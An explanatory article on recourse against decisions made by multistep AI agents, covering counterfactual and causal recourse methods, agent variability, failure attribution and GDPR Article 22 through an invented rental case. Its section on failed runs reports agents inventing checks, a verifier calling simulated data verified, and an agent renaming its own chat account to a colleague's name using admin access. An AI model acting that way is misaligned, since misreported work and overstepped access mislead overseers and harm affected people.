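# Recourse against decisions made by multistep AI agents

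## What is recourse, and what changes when an agent makes the decision?

Recourse is a person's practical ability to get an unfavourable decision changed. Someone who is refused a loan, a tenancy or a job, or whose benefits are stopped, can sometimes find out why, ask what would change the result, or have someone look again. Since the late 2010s researchers have built methods to help people do this, nearly all for statistical models that turn a fixed list of facts about a person into a score. Organisations are now giving some of the same work to AI agents, which proceed in many steps and choose along the way what to look up and whom to ask. The older methods may not work for decisions made this way.

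The affected person is the person a decision is about, and she is often not the user of the system. A rental applicant, for example, fills in a form and receives a letter, while the software runs on the landlord's side. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), a paper on the supervision of AI agents, points out that the affected person may have no access to the agent's interface or to the trace of what it did. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make or prepare decisions about people, which in this example is the landlord.

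Explanation means telling the affected person why the decision came out as it did. Contestation means challenging the decision as mistaken or unjustified before someone who must answer the challenge and can change the decision. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) describes the two as dependent on each other, because a challenge is arbitrary without an explanation, and an explanation is only "passive information" if there is no way to challenge the decision.

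"Recourse" also has a narrower meaning in machine learning, usually called algorithmic recourse: advice on what the affected person should change about herself. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, a centre of this research, describes the aim as giving people actionable recommendations for overcoming an adverse decision. Moreira and colleagues note that algorithmic recourse covers only part of what contestation involves.

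### Advice, correction, and a challenge to the rule

Someone who has been refused may want advice on how to qualify next time. She may instead think the decision rests on a mistake and want the deployer to correct it. Or she may accept that the deployer applied its rule accurately but object to the rule. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) similarly wrote that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what to change to get a better result in future. They argued that one form of explanation could serve all three aims, but later writers have been less sure.

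Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the purposes by what each one concerns. Recourse in the narrow sense concerns a future decision. Contestability concerns a decision already taken, and they define it as giving the affected person enough information to demand that the deployer revoke that decision. Justification, in their terms, concerns the use of the model as a whole, across everyone it might be applied to. The burden of proof also depends on the purpose. Developers and deployers have to show that a model is reliable, whereas a person contesting a decision about her has to find the error herself, usually with far less information.

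*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes advice from correction by what each assumes about the original decision. A bank that advises an applicant to pay off a debt and reapply assumes that it was right to refuse her in her current circumstances, whereas an applicant who contests the refusal claims that it was wrong. One of the paper's grounds for reversal is an incorrect input. Let *x* be the true facts about the applicant and *x̃* the facts on the deployer's file. If the deployer's own model approves *x* and refuses *x̃*, and she can prove that *x* is true, then the refusal is wrong by the deployer's own standards, and she doesn't need to dispute those standards. The paper's examples are everyday errors: an outdated employment status, a duplicated entry in a credit history, and a court record belonging to someone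 with the same name.

Objections to the rule need different evidence and often a different forum. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that Kevin De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over an algorithm that determined home-care benefits under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Thousands of residents had lost hours of care, so correcting one claimant's file would not have helped the others. De Liban found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain mechanically how the algorithm worked.

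*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 44% of food stamp denials in the United States are incorrect. The estimate covers only one programme and does not measure decisions made by AI agents. But where error rates are similar, a large share of the people who are advised to change their circumstances need the decision corrected instead.

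### The cheapest change that flips the output

Algorithmic recourse grew out of a proposal by Wachter and colleagues, who were writing about European data protection law. They wanted explanations that did not require anyone to examine the model's internal workings. In their example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that she would have received the loan if her income had been £45,000. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened in the same case if something specific had been different. It describes only how the result depends on facts outside the model.

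To find such a statement, one holds the model *f* fixed and searches for a new input *x′* that is as close as possible to the person's actual input *x* and yields the desired output *y′*:

arg min over *x′*, max over λ, of  λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term penalises candidates that miss the desired output. The second penalises distance from the person's real situation. In practice the search starts with a small weight λ and raises it until the output comes close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the change in each feature after dividing it by that feature's typical spread in the data:

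*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature *k*, is the median distance of people's values from the median value. Dividing by it puts euros and missed payments on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences rather than their squares tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, which are easier to read.

This formula doesn't require that the person can make the change. In one experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data that tends to produce models biased against Black students. They then looked for the smallest change that would give each of five students an average predicted score. For the two Black students, that change included being white. This is useless as advice, but it is valuable evidence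 for challenging the rule because it shows that the prediction depends on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race played no part.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, built the missing restriction into the problem. They define recourse as the ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model, and they search over actions *a* that a particular person could take:

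minimise cost(*a*; *x*)  subject to  *f*(*x* + *a*) = +1  and  *a* ∈ *A*(*x*)

Here *A*(*x*) is the set of feasible actions for someone with features *x*. Age is immutable, so its only permitted change is zero. Someone can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and their number of credit cards can change only by whole numbers. For linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold, a standard solver either finds the easiest action that flips the decision or proves that none exists. The proof matters because failing to find an action doesn't show that there isn't one. Ustun and colleagues compile the solutions into a "flipset", a list of alternative changes that would each secure approval, and propose adding it to the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse.

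A small example shows the machinery. Suppose a lender approves an application when

0.001 × monthly income in euros − 0.5 × missed payments ≥ 2

An applicant earns €2,200 a month and has one missed payment. Her score is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7, which is 0.3 below the threshold of 2. Each additional euro of monthly income adds 0.001, so earning €300 more a month would raise her score to exactly 2 and reverse the decision. Clearing the missed payment would also reverse it, by adding 0.5 and raising her score to 2.2.

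Whether the applicant is advised to earn more or clear the missed payment depends on how the size of each change is measured. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that feature in the data. If the spread is €600 for income and one for missed payments, earning €300 more a month scores 300/600 = 0.5 and clearing one payment scores 1, so the advice is to earn more. If the spread for income is €200, the extra income scores 1.5 and the advice is to clear the payment. The applicant's circumstances are the same in both cases, and neither income score reflects how hard it would be for her to earn another €300 a month.

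Now suppose she lives on a fixed pension and the missed payment will stay on her credit file for years. Then *A*(*x*) contains no action that reaches the threshold, so she has no recourse. Ustun and colleagues prove that if a linear model uses only features people can alter and does not give everyone the same answer, everyone it rejects has recourse. If the model also uses a feature people cannot alter, some may have no way to get approved, however accurate the model is.

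All of this assumes the model stays fixed. Kayastha (2025), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, calls that a major limitation, since lenders retrain their models and good advice can become outdated before anyone acts on it. The search also starts from *x*, the facts on file, and assumes they are settled before the model runs, an assumption that gets less attention in this literature.

### Agents and trajectories

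An AI agent gathers input as it works, so it does not start from a settled *x*. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent based on a large language model as a system that runs in a loop, planning how to make progress on a task, acting with the tools available and observing the outcome. By their definition, a system without this loop is not an agent, even if it contains a language model. The language model does the planning. Software around it, which they call the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new input. Further software, the scaffold, connects it to particular tools such as a database, a web browser or an email account. The trajectory is the full sequence of observations, reasoning, tool calls and actions in one run.

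When the decision is about a person, the loop lets the system help produce the evidence to which it later applies the rule. Human caseworkers have always done this. Magesh and colleagues describe how an official handling an unemployment claim in Colorado compares the worker's and employer's accounts of why the worker left, decides which discrepancies to pursue, and writes questions to one or both of them. A claimant may mention safety at work in passing, and whether this helps her depends on somebody following it up. In the system they tested, a language model suggested topics and drafted questions, but an official chose what to ask. An agent can also make that choice and send the questions.

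Some deployers already use agents to prepare such decisions. Rachapudi and Knospe, in *Inside the AI agent that gets benefits to people faster*, describe one that their company, Promise, built for programmes that help low-income households in the United States pay for heat and electricity. The agent reads income documents, verifies information, applies the programme's rules and produces a determination. Its language model interprets the documents, while ordinary code calculates income and looks up thresholds, so that the model cannot invent a sum. Human reviewers validate the straightforward cases and take over the complex and borderline ones. In its first month the agent sped up approvals for nearly 14,000 applicants. The company reports precision above 96%, against a baseline of about 90% for human reviewers. It gives no figure for eligible households whose applications the agent wrongly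 flagged as incomplete, and these households would need recourse.

The insurer Allianz has used agents since July 2025 for Australian claims over food spoiled in power cuts. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, separate agents check the customer's cover, match the claim to a weather event, look for signs of fraud and work out the payment. An audit agent then summarises their decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. Allianz's later *For People. For Pets. For Trust* adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. The checks appear to run in roughly the same order for every claim, so this system is a borderline case between an agent and a fixed workflow. In lending, the American bank First Internet Bank used agents to cut the time for compliance reviews of applicants for government-backed small-business loans from between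 eight and ten hours to under one hour, according to PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026).

In both the Promise and Allianz systems, a person reviews the agent's work before a refusal is issued. The protection this gives depends on what that person sees. An employee who reads a summary of the agents' findings will not easily notice evidence the agents never looked for.

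### Mara's application

Automated systems also shape housing decisions. The CalMatters commentary *People — not computers — should be deciding if my family can rent* (2026) complains that they often sway rental companies and leave rejected families with little recourse. The following case is invented, but an agent with access to documents, email and a database could carry out each step.

A landlord requires €2,500 of confirmed monthly income. Mara, who wants to rent a flat, earns €2,000 in salary and €700 from freelance work for one client. The landlord's agent handles her application as follows:

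1. It reads her application form.
2. It fetches her bank statements.
3. It labels each incoming payment.
4. It writes to the payers of everything it has labelled as income and asks them to confirm.
5. It adds up the confirmed income.
6. It applies the €2,500 rule.
7. It refuses the application.
8. It enters the refusal in a tenant database that other landlords share.

At step 3, the agent mislabels the €700 as a transfer between Mara's own accounts, so it never writes to her client. Her employer confirms the salary, the total comes to €2,000, and the rule requires a refusal.

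When the classifier method is applied to this result, the only feature is confirmed income. Its value is €2,000 and the threshold is €2,500, so the smallest change that flips the output is €500 more per month. That is correct as a description of steps 5 to 7 but wrong as advice to Mara, because she already qualifies if her client confirms what it pays her. Earning €500 more might not even work. If she took on another €500 of work for the same client and the agent labelled the larger payment the same way, her confirmed income would still be €2,000. If her salary rose by €500 she would pass, but only through effort that the landlord's rule never required.

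The number could also help Mara check her data, which Wachter and colleagues saw as one purpose of counterfactuals. A letter telling her that the landlord had confirmed €2,000 would show her that €700 was missing, but not why. Perhaps the client never answered and she should telephone them, or the client denied the payments and she needs to dispute that. The landlord might not count freelance income, in which case she would have to challenge the rule. Or perhaps nobody asked the client. All four produce the same total and the same counterfactual, but each calls for a different response.

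A wrong entry in an ordinary credit file can also cause a wrongful refusal, but here the agent's mislabelling of the payment at step 3 also cancelled the enquiry at step 4 that would have exposed the error. This complicates the remedy that Freiesleben and colleagues describe, in which the person proves the true value and the deployer runs its model again. Mara can prove that she received €700, but not that it was confirmed income, because no confirmation exists until someone writes to her client and the client replies, which is the step that was skipped. The safeguard in Promise's design would not have helped her either, since the arithmetic at step 5 and the threshold at step 6 were both right.

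Mara might also object to the rule itself. If a landlord counts only income that payers confirm by letter, freelancers depend on their clients to write those letters, and a tax return might be equally good evidence. She could make this objection even if the agent had labelled every payment correctly. If the objection failed, she could still be entitled to have the label corrected.

After step 8, Mara's refusal is in a database where the next landlord, or the next landlord's agent, will read it as a fact about her. A deployer that finds a mistake in a classifier's score can compute the score again. But *When Agents Act Unwatched* warns that repeating a task does not necessarily repair effects outside the system and may deepen the problem. A second, correct run on Mara's application could approve her for this flat and still leave the old refusal in the database.

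## Which assumptions behind recourse fail for an agent?

Advice on reversing a refusal is a prediction that a person who makes a certain change and applies again will succeed. This prediction can fail even with an ordinary classifier, because changing one feature can change others, competitors may improve, or the person may manage only part of the change. Researchers have partial remedies for these problems, but most keep the classifier fixed, and several assumptions that come with a fixed classifier fail for an agent.

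### Why advice fails even with a classifier

The methods of Wachter and colleagues and of Ustun and colleagues treat each feature as something a person can change on its own. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, show what can go wrong with a lender that looks only at income and spending, both on a standardised scale. It approves a loan when income exceeds spending by at least 1. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so the obvious advice is to raise her income by 0.5. But people who earn more also tend to spend more. If each extra unit of income brings α units of extra spending, the gap grows by only 1 − α per unit, and the increase she needs is

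δ = 0.5 / (1 − α)

With α = 0.5 she needs twice the advised increase. With α at 1 or above, no pay rise will get her the loan.

Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, credit the general remedy to Karimi and colleagues, who published it in 2021. Instead of simply adding the change δ to the person's file, one passes it through a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on the others:

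minimise cost(*x*, δ)  subject to  *f*(*x* | do(*x*ⱼ + δⱼ)) = 1

The "do" means that the person changes feature *j* and everything it affects changes too. These further changes can also work in her favour. In Boxer and Neill's simulated mortgage market, an applicant's credit score rises by 40 points for every ten percentage points of her credit that she leaves unused, so a smaller change may be enough.

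Lenders rarely know the causal model, and they can't always learn it from data. Plečko and colleagues construct two models that produce identical data, even in experiments, but an applicant who takes the same action in both is approved in only one.

They also point out that a second application is a new event. In their example, a student's exam score is 1 point for attending office hours, plus twice her ability, minus her stress, plus her sleep, and the pass mark is 1. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a standard normal distribution. A student who skipped office hours scores 0. If everything else stayed fixed, attending would raise her score to exactly 1 and she would pass. But when she attends and resits two weeks later, her ability is the same and her stress and sleep are new. Given what the examiner can see, her new score centres on 1, so her chance of passing is one half.

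Plečko and colleagues, like Karimi and colleagues before them, look for the easiest action that raises the probability of approval to a chosen level *t*. Computing this probability requires knowing how closely a person's second result tracks her first. When they varied the assumed strength of this link on the records of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, the predicted results spread out as the link weakened. A lender can't determine the strength of the link from its ordinary records. It would need data on the same people before and after they acted on advice, and the paper's own tests on such data used simulated pairs.

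Other applicants matter too when there is a limited amount to hand out. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated a lender that starts with 100 applicants and gives loans to the ten highest scorers in each of 50 rounds. Winners leave, between eight and twelve newcomers arrive, and everyone else receives advice on how to reach the lowest score that succeeded in that round. They ran each setting 20 times and measured what they call recourse reliability:

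reliability = people who reached the advised score and got the loan / all people who reached the advised score

In the version where applicants followed the advice exactly, reliability was close to zero once about half of them acted in each round and at least nine newcomers arrived. So many people reached the old threshold that reaching it was no longer enough. In some other settings the threshold fell over time, and people had worked harder than they needed to.

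The obvious fix is to set higher target scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) trained a system by trial and error to choose targets that would still suffice up to *T* rounds later. In the paper's simulation, advice aimed at the most recent threshold had a reliability of about 0.4. The trained system's advice could reach about 0.95, but its targets became harder as *T* grew, and fewer people managed to meet them and reapply. Neither simulation used real applicants. Both also assume a fixed number of places, which suits a lending budget or a single flat better than a benefit that goes to everyone who qualifies.

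People also carry out advice imperfectly. Someone who aims to earn $1,000 more may end up with $990, and if the plan has several steps, the shortfalls can add up. In *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) added small random errors to every step and counted how often the final result no longer flipped the decision, using datasets on German credit, American incomes and criminal risk scores. Advice from the method of Wachter and colleagues failed in 75%, 68% and 67% of trials. The version of Xuan and Sokol's method that plans for accumulating errors failed in 23%, 4% and 1%, although on the credit data it found valid advice for only 71% of the people refused. A rival method, built to withstand a single error at the end, still failed 70% of the time on the credit data. It recommended larger changes, which left more room for errors to build up. The researchers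 assumed the size of the errors and did not measure how far real applicants fall short.

### Advice that hides the reason

Even reliable advice may be the wrong thing to tell someone. In *Explanation Hacking*, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024) imagine a bank that refuses a 65-year-old woman a loan, mainly because of her age. She would have received the loan if she had been five to ten years younger, or if she had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. A recourse method discards the first counterfactual because nobody can get younger. The bank therefore tells her only about her debt and income, and she never learns that her age counted against her, which might have given her grounds for a challenge.

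The advice also makes the refusal look like her problem to fix. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare this to a fire that spreads through a block of flats because the developer broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully tell the tenants that it would not have spread if they had kept no furniture or books along the walls. They call the wider danger "explanation hacking", where a deployer searches the thousands of true counterfactuals a complex model can yield for one decision and picks one that suits its interests, much as a researcher can keep running tests until one comes out significant.

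The best reply is that the bank can give her both the main reason for the refusal and, separately, advice on what she could do about it. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept this, but ask that the reason always accompany the advice, that deployers call the advice a recommendation rather than an explanation, and that they fix their method for choosing counterfactuals in advance. On those terms, the objection applies only to giving advice without the reason. The bank would still need a way to rank reasons to identify the main one, and Sullivan and Kasirzadeh concede that there is no agreed method.

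Boxer and Neill respond to the complaint about responsibility by training the decision model so that more of the people it refuses have a feasible route to approval. This puts some of the work back on the deployer, but the 65-year-old still would not learn that her age counted against her.

When an agent makes the decision, the deployer has a wider choice of true statements about it. Mara's landlord can truthfully tell her that her confirmed income was €500 too low, which is why the rule produced a refusal at step 7. But the total was wrong because of a label attached at step 3, and a landlord who has not examined the run may not know about that label. The reply that deployers should give both the reason and the advice assumes that they know the reason.

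### The agent gathers its own inputs

Most recourse methods share five assumptions, all of which fail in Mara's case. The assumptions are that the inputs exist before the decision, the same inputs always give the same output, the decision happens at a single moment, the system stays the same until the person reapplies, and the decision changes nothing until someone acts on it.

In the formulas above, *x* is a row in a table. Every applicant has the same columns, all filled in before the model runs. Mara's agent fills in her row as it works, and the columns may differ between applicants. It might ask one applicant for a tax return, telephone another's former landlord, and look up a third applicant's employer in a business register.

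The lack of a fixed set of features undermines parts of the method that look purely technical. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the typical spread of that feature across people, but a document that the agent requested from only one applicant has no spread to compute. Ustun and colleagues use a complete list of the features and the permitted changes to each to prove that a refused person has no recourse. No such list exists for an agent that can always open another file or write to another person.

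The actions that would help are different as well. Mara could have written on her form that a particular client pays her €700 on the first of every month, or attached the contract. Either might have led the agent to label the payment correctly and write to the client, without any change in her income. For Ustun and colleagues, the set of feasible actions *A*(*x*) contains changes to the applicant's circumstances. For an agent, it should also contain changes to the evidence she supplies, which may be much easier to make. These may also be unfair, since an applicant who happens to know which details prompt the right enquiry could do better than an equally qualified applicant who doesn't.

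Causal recourse in its present form does not solve this problem. Its equations describe how income affects spending, but Mara would need equations for how a sentence on a form affects what the agent asks next. She would therefore have to compute counterfactuals over whole sequences of actions.

### The same application can get different answers

A linear scoring model gives Mara the same score every time it runs on the same file, but a language model may not, even when the deployer sets its "temperature" to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) attributes the remaining variation to the provider's servers, which group requests into batches, shift them between machines and round numbers to save memory.

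To measure how much this matters, that paper ran the same 100 database tasks three times with each of three models. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, 93 tasks had the same outcome in all three runs. With DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o, 78 or 79 did. The remaining 7 to 22 tasks passed on one attempt and failed on another under identical conditions.

When an agent repeats a task, the steps it takes vary more than its answer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs and counts how many different sequences of actions an agent takes on the same task. The average was 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of this variation could come from the tools, since a web search may return new results. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) therefore tests agents on 19 tasks with ten simulated tools that always return the same response to the same request, so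 any variation comes from the model.

For Mara, the outcome matters more than the steps the agent takes, and different steps may still lead to approval. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may vary less. Tests on database queries also don't reliably indicate how often a tenancy decision would change. To find that out, a landlord has to test the agent on tenancy applications.

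Suppose the landlord does this with Mara's original file. He connects the agent to a simulated mailbox, in which the client confirms any payment the agent asks about, and runs it 20 times. Thirteen runs refuse her and seven approve. The estimated refusal rate is 13/20, or 65%, and its standard error is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 20) ≈ 0.107

or about 11 percentage points. Two standard errors either side give a range from 44% to 86%, so 20 runs don't even establish that the agent refuses her more often than it approves her. Getting the standard error down to 3 points would take about 250 runs.

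The seven approvals show that the refusal was partly a matter of chance, which is a good reason to reopen the case. But the proof that Mara qualifies is her client's payments, not the approvals. Nor would 20 refusals out of 20 prove that the landlord was right. In the database tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent of the three models, and it failed the same 28 tasks every time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard task, and in 52 of them it was wrong. A landlord who reruns the agent and gets the same answer therefore still hasn't checked whether the decision was right.

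Advice must also be stated as a probability. "Earn €500 more and you will pass" becomes a claim that earning €500 more lowers the chance of refusal from 65% to some smaller figure. Plečko and colleagues use a condition that fits this kind of advice, a probability of approval of at least *t*. In their exam example, though, the uncertainty comes from the student's life, while some of Mara's comes from the deployer's system. It is hard to see why she should bear the risk of how a server happened to batch her application.

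### An early error can decide the case

With a classifier, the decision happens when the score meets the threshold. Mara's letter would place her refusal at step 7, when the agent applied the €2,500 rule, but the outcome had been certain since step 3.

In runs that fail, the fault commonly seems to occur long before the failure becomes visible. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, mostly working on research questions. For each run, they looked for the earliest fault that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from their main source, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after a further two-thirds of the run. They also cite an analysis of 1,794 runs of coding agents, in which the first error tended to come early and its symptoms much later.

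Across the 95 runs, 42% of the faults were wrong decisions by an agent that had adequate information. In another 26%, the agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never performed. In 74 runs, the agents kept the faulty belief or plan and used it again, typically passing it to another agent that acted on it.

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs no agent mentioned the contradiction, and in 19 an agent acknowledged the problem and carried on. In one of those 19, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. If Mara listed her freelance work on the application form, her case fits this pattern, because the form the agent read at step 1 contradicted the label it chose at step 3.

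These figures call for some caution because a language model did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have no data on how far people following the same written protocol would agree with it. They did compare its results with existing human labels for the 88 runs, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The model's result was within one step of the human label in 52 runs (59%). The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents fail.

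A simple calculation often stands in for that missing rate. If each step has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or 39%. For Mara's eight steps it would be just under 8%.

An agent's errors are not independent. Mara's agent skipped the enquiry to her client because it had already mislabelled the payment. The same model also performs many of the steps, so if it misinterprets a bank statement at one step, it will probably do so again at another.

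The number of runs affected by a 1% error rate per step depends on whether the errors are independent. Over 100 runs of 50 steps each, that rate produces about 50 errors. If they are independent, they are spread over about 39 runs. If they always occur together, a single run could contain all 50. Real agents fall somewhere in between, so for a given error rate, assuming independence tends to overstate how many runs contain an error and understate how many errors those runs contain. Even if errors are independent, the calculation doesn't give the rate of wrong decisions, because some errors are harmless and an agent may correct others.

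A check is also weaker when it depends on the work it is checking. Suppose the landlord adds a second agent that catches 90% of labelling errors. If its mistakes are independent of the first agent's, an error rate of 1% falls to 0.1%. If it works from the first agent's list of labelled payments instead of the bank statement, it will find that the confirmed income adds up to €2,000 and miss the labelling error every time.

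In Mara's case, a counterfactual about step 7 therefore addresses the wrong step. She needs the landlord to find the step where the error entered, a problem researchers call failure attribution.

### The system may change before she reapplies

Lenders retrain their models, and thresholds also moved in the simulations above. An agent has more parts that can change. The landlord may edit its instructions or connect a new tool, and the company that supplies the language model may replace it with a newer version. If the agent has a memory, it may also carry a conclusion from Mara's first application into her second. Wang and colleagues warn that a false assumption can persist in memory and that other agents can then reuse it.

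Research on repeated decisions mostly leaves this out. *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (2026) plans advice for a person who faces the same classifier over several rounds. It proves that, under certain conditions, including diminishing returns from extra help, spreading help over the rounds does at least as well as saving it all for the last one. But "sequential" refers to the person's repeated applications, and each decision is still a single calculation.

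Suppose Mara spends three months looking for work that pays another €500 a month. By then, someone else has probably rented the flat. She applies to a different landlord, whose agent uses another model and asks for tax returns. The first landlord's advice did not cover how this second agent makes decisions.

Ceccon and colleagues try to keep advice valid by forecasting how the competition will develop. A landlord could more simply promise to keep the €2,500 rule for six months and to accept any applicant who meets it, whatever the agent concludes. He controls the rule, but he cannot guarantee how next month's version of someone else's language model will label a bank transfer, so a promise that covered only the rule would leave Mara exposed to the same error again.

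### The agent acts before anyone reviews the decision

A classifier's score has no effect until a person or another system uses it, but Mara's agent had effects throughout its run. At step 4 it wrote to her employer, who now knows that she is looking for a flat, and at step 8 it entered the refusal in the shared tenant database.

That entry changes the inputs to her next application. The sequential model just described represents such changes as *x*ₜ₊₁ = τ(*x*ₜ, *y*ₜ), where a person's profile in the next round depends on her present profile and on the decision about her. The function τ, which the method learns from data, describes how people's circumstances develop, for example after a bank turns them down. In Mara's case, the agent changes her profile directly and immediately. Improving her circumstances, the usual remedy, doesn't reverse that change. Even if she earned €500 more and met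 the rule comfortably, the refusal would still be on her record.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that left a lasting mark of this kind. Its task, in a simulated software company, was to get the location of some code from a colleague called Alex Turner and then start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. It never changed the name back, so anyone who later looked in the directory would have found the wrong person.

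Nobody knows how often this happens. In 92 of the 95 failed runs, no action touched a shared or outside system, because the test tasks ran in closed environments. Agents that deployers connect to real databases and email accounts have many more chances to touch such systems. Correcting one of their decisions includes tracing its effects and undoing them where possible, but a corrected decision won't get the flat back for Mara if the landlord has already let it to someone else.

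### Where the old methods still work

Some agents, such as Promise's benefits agent described earlier, use a language model to establish the facts and ordinary code to make the decision. Like a classifier, the code takes a fixed list of facts and always returns the same result for the same list.

For many applicants that is enough. Suppose another person applies to Mara's landlord with a salary of €2,200, which their employer has confirmed, and no other income. The smallest change that would reverse the result is €300 more a month. This is sound advice as long as the landlord keeps his rule.

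The old methods apply when the agent fills in the same fields for everyone, when code or a fixed model turns those fields into the decision, and when the affected person agrees that the fields are right. An agent that collects payslips and passes a set list of figures to a credit-scoring model meets the first two conditions. For applicants whose figures are correct, the lender can then use the flipsets of Ustun and colleagues and apply the causal corrections where it knows enough to make them. The methods suit means-tested benefits even better if everyone who qualifies gets paid, because other claimants cannot raise the threshold.

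An agent that reads CVs and writes an overall judgement of each candidate has no fixed decision rule at its core. It may pick out different facts about different candidates and weigh them differently from one run to the next. A deployer can test for this by holding the facts fixed and running the last stage many times. If the result changes, recourse methods designed for classifiers do not apply directly.

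Where there is a core, the deployer should show the person the facts before giving her any advice. A list that read "salary, €2,000, confirmed" and "€700, transfer between own accounts" would have shown Mara the error at once.

One tool from this research, Fonseca and colleagues' measure of reliability, works even without a core. It is the share of people who succeed among those who follow their letter's advice and apply again. A landlord or a benefits office could compute it for an agent without knowing how the agent reaches its decisions. Mislabelled payments, variation between runs and changes of model would all lower the figure. It would still leave out everyone who gave up after the first refusal, including those who had qualified all along.

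## When does the law treat an agent's action as an automated decision?

European data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. They can ask for a human to intervene, put their side of the case and contest the result. Without such a decision, Mara would have only her general rights over her data, including the right to have errors corrected. Lawmakers had in mind a single decision, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. An agent takes many steps, and it isn't obvious which of them is the decision.

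### Article 22 and Mara's eight steps

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, sets the test for an automated decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union divided this test into three conditions in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 (case C-634/21). There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similarly significant degree.

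The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a deployer that takes such a decision without a permitted ground breaks the law even if the affected person never objects. The permitted grounds are that the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, that EU or national law authorises it, or that the person has explicitly consented.

The decision to refuse Mara appears to meet all three conditions. The agent compared €2,000 with €2,500 at step 6 and refused her at step 7, and no person took part in either step. She had no right to the flat, so the refusal had no legal effect in the strict sense, and she has to show that it affected her to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, and missing out on a home is usually at least as serious. A court might disagree if many similar flats were available to rent nearby.

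The other steps are harder to classify. Reading the form, fetching the bank statements and adding up the income look like preparation. The message to Mara's employer at step 4 had an effect outside the agent, but probably not a significant one. The agent's failure to write to her client did more harm, but Article 22 covers decisions, and that omission is hard to call a decision unless one traces it back to the label at step 3.

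This hardly matters as long as no person is involved, because Mara can contest the refusal on the ground that the label was wrong. But if the landlord has an employee sign each refusal, the signature may turn step 7 into a human decision. Mara would then have to find an automated decision earlier in the run or go without the extra rights.

### Can an earlier step be the decision?

The SCHUFA case concerned an earlier step of this sort. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked SCHUFA what data the score was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but argued that the lender had made the decision.

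The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when choosing whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The judges worried that applicants would lack protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. An applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender usually could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

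The label on Mara's €700 had at least as much influence as a credit score, because everything from step 4 to step 7 depended on it. If the label came from an outside service that reads bank statements and reports each applicant's income to landlords, the case would be close to SCHUFA, and the reported income could be an automated decision even if the landlord signed every refusal himself. The service might argue that it reports facts, whereas a credit score is a prediction. That argument is weak for a total income figure, which the landlord uses much as a lender uses a score, but stronger for a single label among hundreds of payments.

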